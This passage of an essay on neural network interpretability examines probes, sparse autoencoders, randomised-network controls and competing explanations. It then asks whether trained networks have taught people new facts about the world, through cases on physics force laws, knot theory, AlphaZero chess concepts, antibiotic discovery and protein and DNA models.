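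Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find such translations in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. In the task they chose, a text mentions Juana and Kristi, then breaks off just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which name is repeated and answers with the other. Only the two largest of the four model sizes they tested had learned the task. With a flexible translation, itself a neural network, the algorithm matched even untrained models 100% of the time. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task, because models with random weights can't.

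Linear translations, by contrast, came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance. This suggests that they were detecting something the model had learned in training. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They add that a linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model, so the translation may also have learned some of the task.

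### What random networks contain

Researchers who use probes faced the same problem earlier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags from its training text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising words.

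| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural one memorises so well that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Considering the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but the gap was larger for the second.

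The random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same random tag. The ideal learner for the control task would memorise a list, unlike the ideal learner for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that got 74% of random tags right, which would make it the worst probe in that comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

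A more direct check is to apply a method to an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. Sparse autoencoders are similar to transcoders, but they are trained to reproduce a layer's activations instead of imitating what the layer does. A language model described what each unit in a sample of the autoencoders' units responds to, then used that description to judge which words in other passages activate the unit.

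In many cases, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. They worked barely better than chance in a control where each word got a new random embedding every time it appeared. But most units in the random networks responded to only one token or a few. One unit, for example, responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical equipment or running shoes. In the trained networks, units in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, and some of these units still had accurate descriptions.

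The random networks had learned nothing about "trainers", but the pattern the interpreters found was really in the text. Each token has its own embedding, and even random layers transform it in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can still detect the token. A good description of a unit therefore doesn't show that the network *learned* what the unit responds to. Heap and colleagues stress that they are criticising the scores, and that autoencoders may still capture more in trained networks than in random ones.

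Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead. They fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, or kept that part close to its random starting values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. In one of the versions, training could turn each direction up to 37 degrees away from its random start. That leaves room for learning, so the comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it first appears.

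Their other experiment, which is harder to explain away, used artificial activations made from 3,200 features they had chosen, some far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. So an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well even when most of its units don't match the features that produced those activations.

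### What each reply can answer

Researchers usually answer the sceptic with interventions, in which they change an activation or a weight and check whether the output changes as their account predicts. This addresses the worry that a probe may read a quantity the network never uses, but not Sutter and colleagues' result, because they trained their translations to pass this kind of test. Interventions are more convincing when nobody has tuned the account to predict them, as with Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of "np" and "pd".

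Limiting how complicated a translation may be answers Sutter and colleagues and also helps with probes, but the limit is hard to justify. A linear limit assumes that networks encode variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Too narrow a limit can also hide real structure, as researchers discovered when the usual Fourier transform made a network that multiplies look disordered. It seems better to count the translation as part of the explanation and ask whether the whole is still short, as Ann had to count the bits in her rule for cats and dogs. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring probes by description length. A translation with a separate entry for every name would do badly on such a measure. But measuring length would not help much with Méloux and colleagues' network, where many of the competing explanations are short.

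Tests outside the training data can separate networks that agree on everything inside it, as half-raised switches separate the counting network from the comparing one. Such tests are the best answer to the Rashomon effect when the target can supply the deciding case. For example, a hospital that prescribes differently could show which version of Deep Patient to trust, but no staircase has half-raised switches. New cases can also expose a translation that does the computing itself. The translation that Sutter and colleagues tested passed on new sentences with familiar names but mostly failed on names it hadn't trained on, so new cases have to differ from the training data in the right way.

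Some researchers look for agreement between training runs. Nanda and colleagues found the clock method in all five networks they examined, which makes it unlikely that the method was an accident of one set of starting weights. This partly addresses the problem raised by the Rashomon effect. But those networks had very similar designs, and when Zhong and colleagues changed the attention, they found networks that used the pizza method instead. In the orbit experiments, too, the amount of past data a network could use affected what it learned. Agreement between runs may therefore reflect the architecture as much as the data. Agreement also doesn't show which of several explanations fits a single network, because every run could be ambiguous in the same way.

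The same interpretive method can also give different results when run twice on the same network. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. The network hasn't changed, so the difference comes from the method.

Finally, several explanations can be correct at once. The counting network can be described as computing exclusive or, as counting and then subtracting, or as multiplying its inputs by certain weights. These descriptions differ in how much detail they give. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motion in different terms and make the same predictions. They also allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

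This reply removes much of the apparent conflict, including the choice between "at least one is up" and "both are up" for a unit that counts. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, so the reply doesn't cover all their cases. It also doesn't reconcile the clock and pizza formulas, which give different scores for the same pair of numbers and so can't both be right about the same circle in the same network.

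## Whether people have learned about the world from trained networks

Even if a network had exactly one correct interpretation, that interpretation would describe the network, and not necessarily the world. Suppose a network predicts which of a bakery's loaves will fail to rise, and a researcher finds that it relies on the kitchen's temperature. She has learned something about the network, but to learn whether temperature affects the bread, she has to bake loaves in warm and cold kitchens. She may find that temperature makes no difference, and that it predicts failures only because a less careful baker works on cold days.

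Researchers who study the insides of networks can use a probe to show that a network has information about some property of its target, and can replace activations to show that the network uses that information. Kieval objects that neither result gives people a model they can use to reason about the target.

### From the network to the world

Duede warns against reading a model-directed interpretation as a world-directed one. The mistake is tempting because a network learns its own way of transforming the data, and anyone who interprets those transformations might hope to find mechanisms that science has missed. But he doesn't reject every inference from the network to the world. He cites an earlier argument that the inputs that matter most to a network's accuracy are initial evidence of what matters in the target, which may be enough to decide what to study next.

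Lawler and Sullivan (2020), in *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, distinguish two ways in which a model can contribute to an explanation. In a model explanation, the core of the explanation is the core of the model's content. In a model-induced explanation, building or using the model is decisive in leading people to the explanation, but the explanation need not mention the model. For example, a model from game theory shows that sparrows of a species that varies from pale to dark can avoid conflicts if feather colour signals status. The signalling explains the variation, and a biologist can describe the signalling without mentioning the game.

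Lawler and Sullivan examine three examples that philosophers often use, about honeybees, flowing fluids and the faint extra arcs of rainbows, and conclude that all three are model-induced explanations. If they are right, a network could be as useful as many respected models without containing an explanation, as long as studying it led people to a relation they could then state and test themselves.

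The clearest success would be a previously unknown relation that someone read from a network's internals and others confirmed without the network. If the relation was already known, the researchers may have found it only because they were looking for it. If they needed only the network's predictions, the case doesn't show that anyone can read its weights. Until someone checks the relation outside the network, researchers have learned only about the network.

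### Force laws from graph networks

Computers found formulas in data long before deep learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, an early series of programs that looked for ratios and products that stay constant. One such ratio is the square of a planet's year divided by the cube of its distance from the Sun. In units of the Earth's year and distance, this ratio is 1 for the Earth and 1.88² / 1.524³ ≈ 1.00 for Mars. But the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of variables.

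Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used networks to break such problems into smaller ones. They simulated four or eight particles that push or pull on one another and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration. In a graph network, one small network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at a particle, and a second small network turns the total into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same form, since a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass.

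In one version, each message contained 100 numbers. In another, each message contained two or three, to match the number of dimensions in the simulation. The table compares the two versions on four two-dimensional simulations. "Match" is the R² from fitting the messages with a linear combination of the true forces.

| Simulated force | Prediction error, wide messages | Prediction error, narrow messages | Match, wide | Match, narrow |
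|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric charges | 49 | 50 | 0.016 | 0.947 |
| 1/r attraction | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/r² attraction | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.004 | 0.993 |
| Springs | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.032 | 1.000 |

The narrow and wide networks predict about equally well, but only the narrow network's messages correspond to forces. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law from the narrow network in all eight simulations, four of which were three-dimensional, but never recovered it from the wide network.

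Suppose the network predicts a force f1 from one neighbour's message and f2 from another's. When both neighbours are present, the network adds the messages, and the prediction has to be f1 + f2. The second small network must therefore turn a sum of messages into the sum of their forces, which only a linear function does. If a message has exactly as many numbers as a force, it can only be a rotated or stretched copy of the force. A longer message can also contain information that doesn't affect the force. If the network computes a force by adding two numbers, for example, both (3, 0) and (10, -7) give a force of 3.

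To obtain a formula, Cranmer and colleagues recorded one component of the message for 5,000 pairs of particles and searched for short expressions that fitted it. For the 1/r² force in two dimensions, the candidates included these:

-184 × Δy / r², with an error of 914

-142 × m2 × Δy / r³, with an error of 160

Here m2 is the mass of the particle that exerts the force, r is the distance between the particles, and Δy is the vertical part of that distance. The second formula is an inverse-square law, because Δy/r only gives the direction of the pull. Longer formulas that included the horizontal part reduced the error to 18. Without a network, the same kind of search on the raw positions of all the particles produced a meaningless formula that fitted badly. The network therefore helped the search by isolating the effect of one pair of particles.

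The result also depended heavily on the researchers knowing that forces act between pairs, that forces add up, and how many numbers a force has. They could relax the last assumption by allowing 100 numbers and penalising the network for using them. This version yielded the correct law in six of the eight simulations. It failed for both simulations of electric charges, even though in three dimensions it predicted the charges' accelerations better than any other version. In that case, like the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits, it predicted well without containing the law in a form that this method could find.

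### Weighing the planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used this method to recover Newton's law of gravitation from solar system data, with his second and third laws of motion built into the network. They gave each of the 31 bodies an adjustable number in place of its true mass. The network divided the total force on the body by this number, as Newton's second law divides force by mass. After training, these numbers differed from the true masses by about 9% on average. When they replaced the network's force function with the formula they had extracted and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%.

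The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from, so extracting it did more than translate the network. The masses remained uncertain for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

All this was already known, and the check was less independent than it may seem. Lemos and colleagues took their data, which they call observations, from NASA's HORIZONS system. HORIZONS gives a position for every body at any requested time, and astronomers calculate those positions by fitting the laws of motion and gravitation to observations. The data therefore followed Newton's law more smoothly than telescope measurements would.

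Cranmer and colleagues reported one new formula, which they extracted from a network trained on a simulation with 215,854 halos, or clumps of dark matter. It uses the masses and positions of nearby halos to predict how much denser than average the universe is around a given halo. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

They also repeated the procedure after leaving out the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings, and got a formula of the same form. On the omitted halos, the network's error was 0.142, more than twice its training error of 0.063, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. This is a good sign, because a formula that only summarised the training data would probably have done badly on the omitted halos too.

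However, the formula looks less surprising with the fitted numbers put in. It divides each neighbouring halo's mass by a term that grows with distance to the power of about 20, then adds up the results. Beyond a certain distance, doubling the distance cuts a neighbour's contribution by a factor of about a million, so the formula in effect counts the mass within a fixed radius, as the hand-designed formula does. The density the network had to predict was itself an average over the surrounding region, so the cut-off may partly reflect how the researchers defined that density. The new part is mainly how the result depends on the halo's own mass. The test also used only one simulation, so it doesn't show that the formula holds for real dark matter.

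### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a proof can confirm a relation without relying on the network. Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians on two problems and published the results in *Nature* in 2021. One problem concerned knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops of string. The space around most knots has a natural geometry, with a volume and other measurements. A knot also has a signature, a whole number calculated from a drawing of it. Two of the mathematicians, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, suspected that the geometry and the signature were related but did not know how.

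The team trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric measurements, and it was correct for about 78% of knots. They then used a form of attribution that measures how much the network's error changes when each input changes slightly. The three inputs with the largest effect were the real number λ and the real and imaginary parts of the complex number μ, which describe two translations along the surface of a thin tube around the knot. A network given only these three inputs did about as well as the original.

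With this hint, the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, as the real part of λ/μ. If λ is 10 and μ is 2 + i, then λ/μ is 4 - 2i and the slope is 4. The signature σ should then be close to half of that, or 2. They first conjectured that the gap between 2σ and the slope is never more than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. Several large data sets supported this, but the mathematicians found counterexamples. They then proved a corrected version:

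|2σ - slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Here c is a constant, and the injectivity radius is small when the space around the knot contains very short closed paths.

The relation was new, and it has been proved. But attribution only identified the inputs that mattered. Nobody found the slope in the network's weights or needed to know what its hidden layers computed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has argued that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough for the knots. That seems plausible, since the team could have found the same three numbers by leaving inputs out one at a time. The proof also mattered, because the first conjecture was false and a network trained on the same data could have been very accurate without revealing the exceptions.

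This is a model-induced explanation in Lawler and Sullivan's sense, if one accepts that the network was decisive. It also fits Duede's claim that an important input is a reason to investigate something further. In the second problem, attribution identified particular edges of the large graphs that Geordie Williamson was studying. This helped him find a new way to split up each graph, from which one can calculate a polynomial that mathematicians associate with it. Davis accepts that deep learning played a much larger role in this problem than in the first.

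### Chess lessons for grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it that human players did not have. They searched the network's activations for what they called concepts, which were directions in which the line of play the network chose always scored higher than the lines it rejected.

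Most directions found this way are uninteresting, so the researchers applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it. It also had to be new, which they judged by whether it fitted activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games. Neither filter required anyone to know the concept in advance, so in this respect the study relied less on prior knowledge than the extraction of force laws does.

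Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though by very different amounts. If the two sets were equally hard and studying made no difference, each player would have at most an even chance of improving, and all four would improve at most one time in 16. The result is therefore encouraging but fairly weak evidence that studying helped.

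The experiment also had no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions. The players may have learned something general, such as that the program often plays quiet moves instead of obvious ones, rather than the particular concepts. They also saw AlphaZero's moves, so they could have learned from its output alone. The network's internals determined which positions they studied, but the experiment can't show how much this selection contributed. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the check wasn't fully independent of the network either, though AlphaZero plays well enough for its moves to be a reasonable standard.

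Of these cases, this result still comes closest to people acquiring a skill from a network's activations. It isn't clear that the grandmasters also acquired an explanation, because they received examples of each concept, not a definition, and could have improved without being able to say what they had learned.

### Discoveries from predictions alone

King writes that the most visible successes of AI in science involve prediction. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and biologists learn from these structures without reading the network's weights. They can check the predictions by experiment, for instance with X-rays.

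Sometimes an accurate prediction is itself a discovery. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. The result shows that men's and women's retinas differ in some way visible in photographs, but it doesn't show what the difference is.

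Researchers can learn more by giving a network carefully chosen inputs. Felix Wong and colleagues did this in a search for antibiotics, published in *Nature* in 2023. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic the compounds were to human cells. They trained graph networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising compounds, they cut away atoms in different ways to find a small part of the molecule that still scored highly, then grouped the compounds that shared such a part.

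The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. One group of compounds worked against strains that resist existing drugs, and a compound from that group reduced infections in mice. So the researchers found a new relation between a chemical structure and antibiotic activity, and experiments on bacteria and mice confirmed it. This is a better discovery than any of the force laws. But the method needs only the network's scores for whole and partial molecules, so it would work equally well if the researchers couldn't inspect the weights.

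A person who thinks weights are only a procedure can accept all three results. The results show that trained networks capture relations in the world that people did not know about, but they do not show that people can find those relations by studying the weights.

### Features in protein and genome models

Biology is a promising place to look for new knowledge inside networks, because some networks trained on biological data predict things that no existing theory does. Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a network from Meta that learned to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They reported up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds to other molecules, compared with at most 46 individual neurons per layer. ESM-2 was trained on sequences alone, without labels for these concepts.

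These matches are evidence that the network captures real biology, but researchers find them by comparing features with a database of what biologists already know. Many other features match nothing in the database. Some may correspond to undiscovered biology and others may be accidents of the autoencoder, but researchers can't tell which from the database. Simon and Zou also used features to suggest missing database entries, where a protein seemed to contain a known pattern that was absent from its record. Such a suggestion can be new and correct, but it adds a case of a known relation instead of revealing an unknown one.

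The same applies to Evo 2, a network that the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA from across the tree of life and announced in 2025. With the company Goodfire, they found features that respond to the boundaries of genes' coding segments and to viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. The feature for viral DNA also responded to short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. The network made this connection without labels, which is impressive, but the researchers could recognise it only because biologists had discovered the origin of these pieces about twenty years earlier.

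In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente made a stronger claim. Prima Mente trains networks on the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and one of its networks could help detect Alzheimer's disease. The companies examined what this network relied on and reported that much of the signal came from the lengths of the fragments, which they described as a new class of biomarker for the disease. They reported that a simple classifier based on these lengths also worked on a separate group of patients.

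This nearly meets all three conditions, with some reservations. Researchers had already used fragment lengths to detect cancer, so the companies knew that length was worth checking, even if nobody had connected it with Alzheimer's. The evidence also comes from the companies that built and studied the network. And fragment lengths can change for reasons unrelated to the brain. If a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells break down and release longer pieces of DNA. If patients' samples tended to wait longer than those of healthy people, a network could learn to detect the delay. More research on the weights would not remove this link uncertainty. Another group could test the claim without the network by measuring fragments in new blood samples, handled identically for patients and healthy people.
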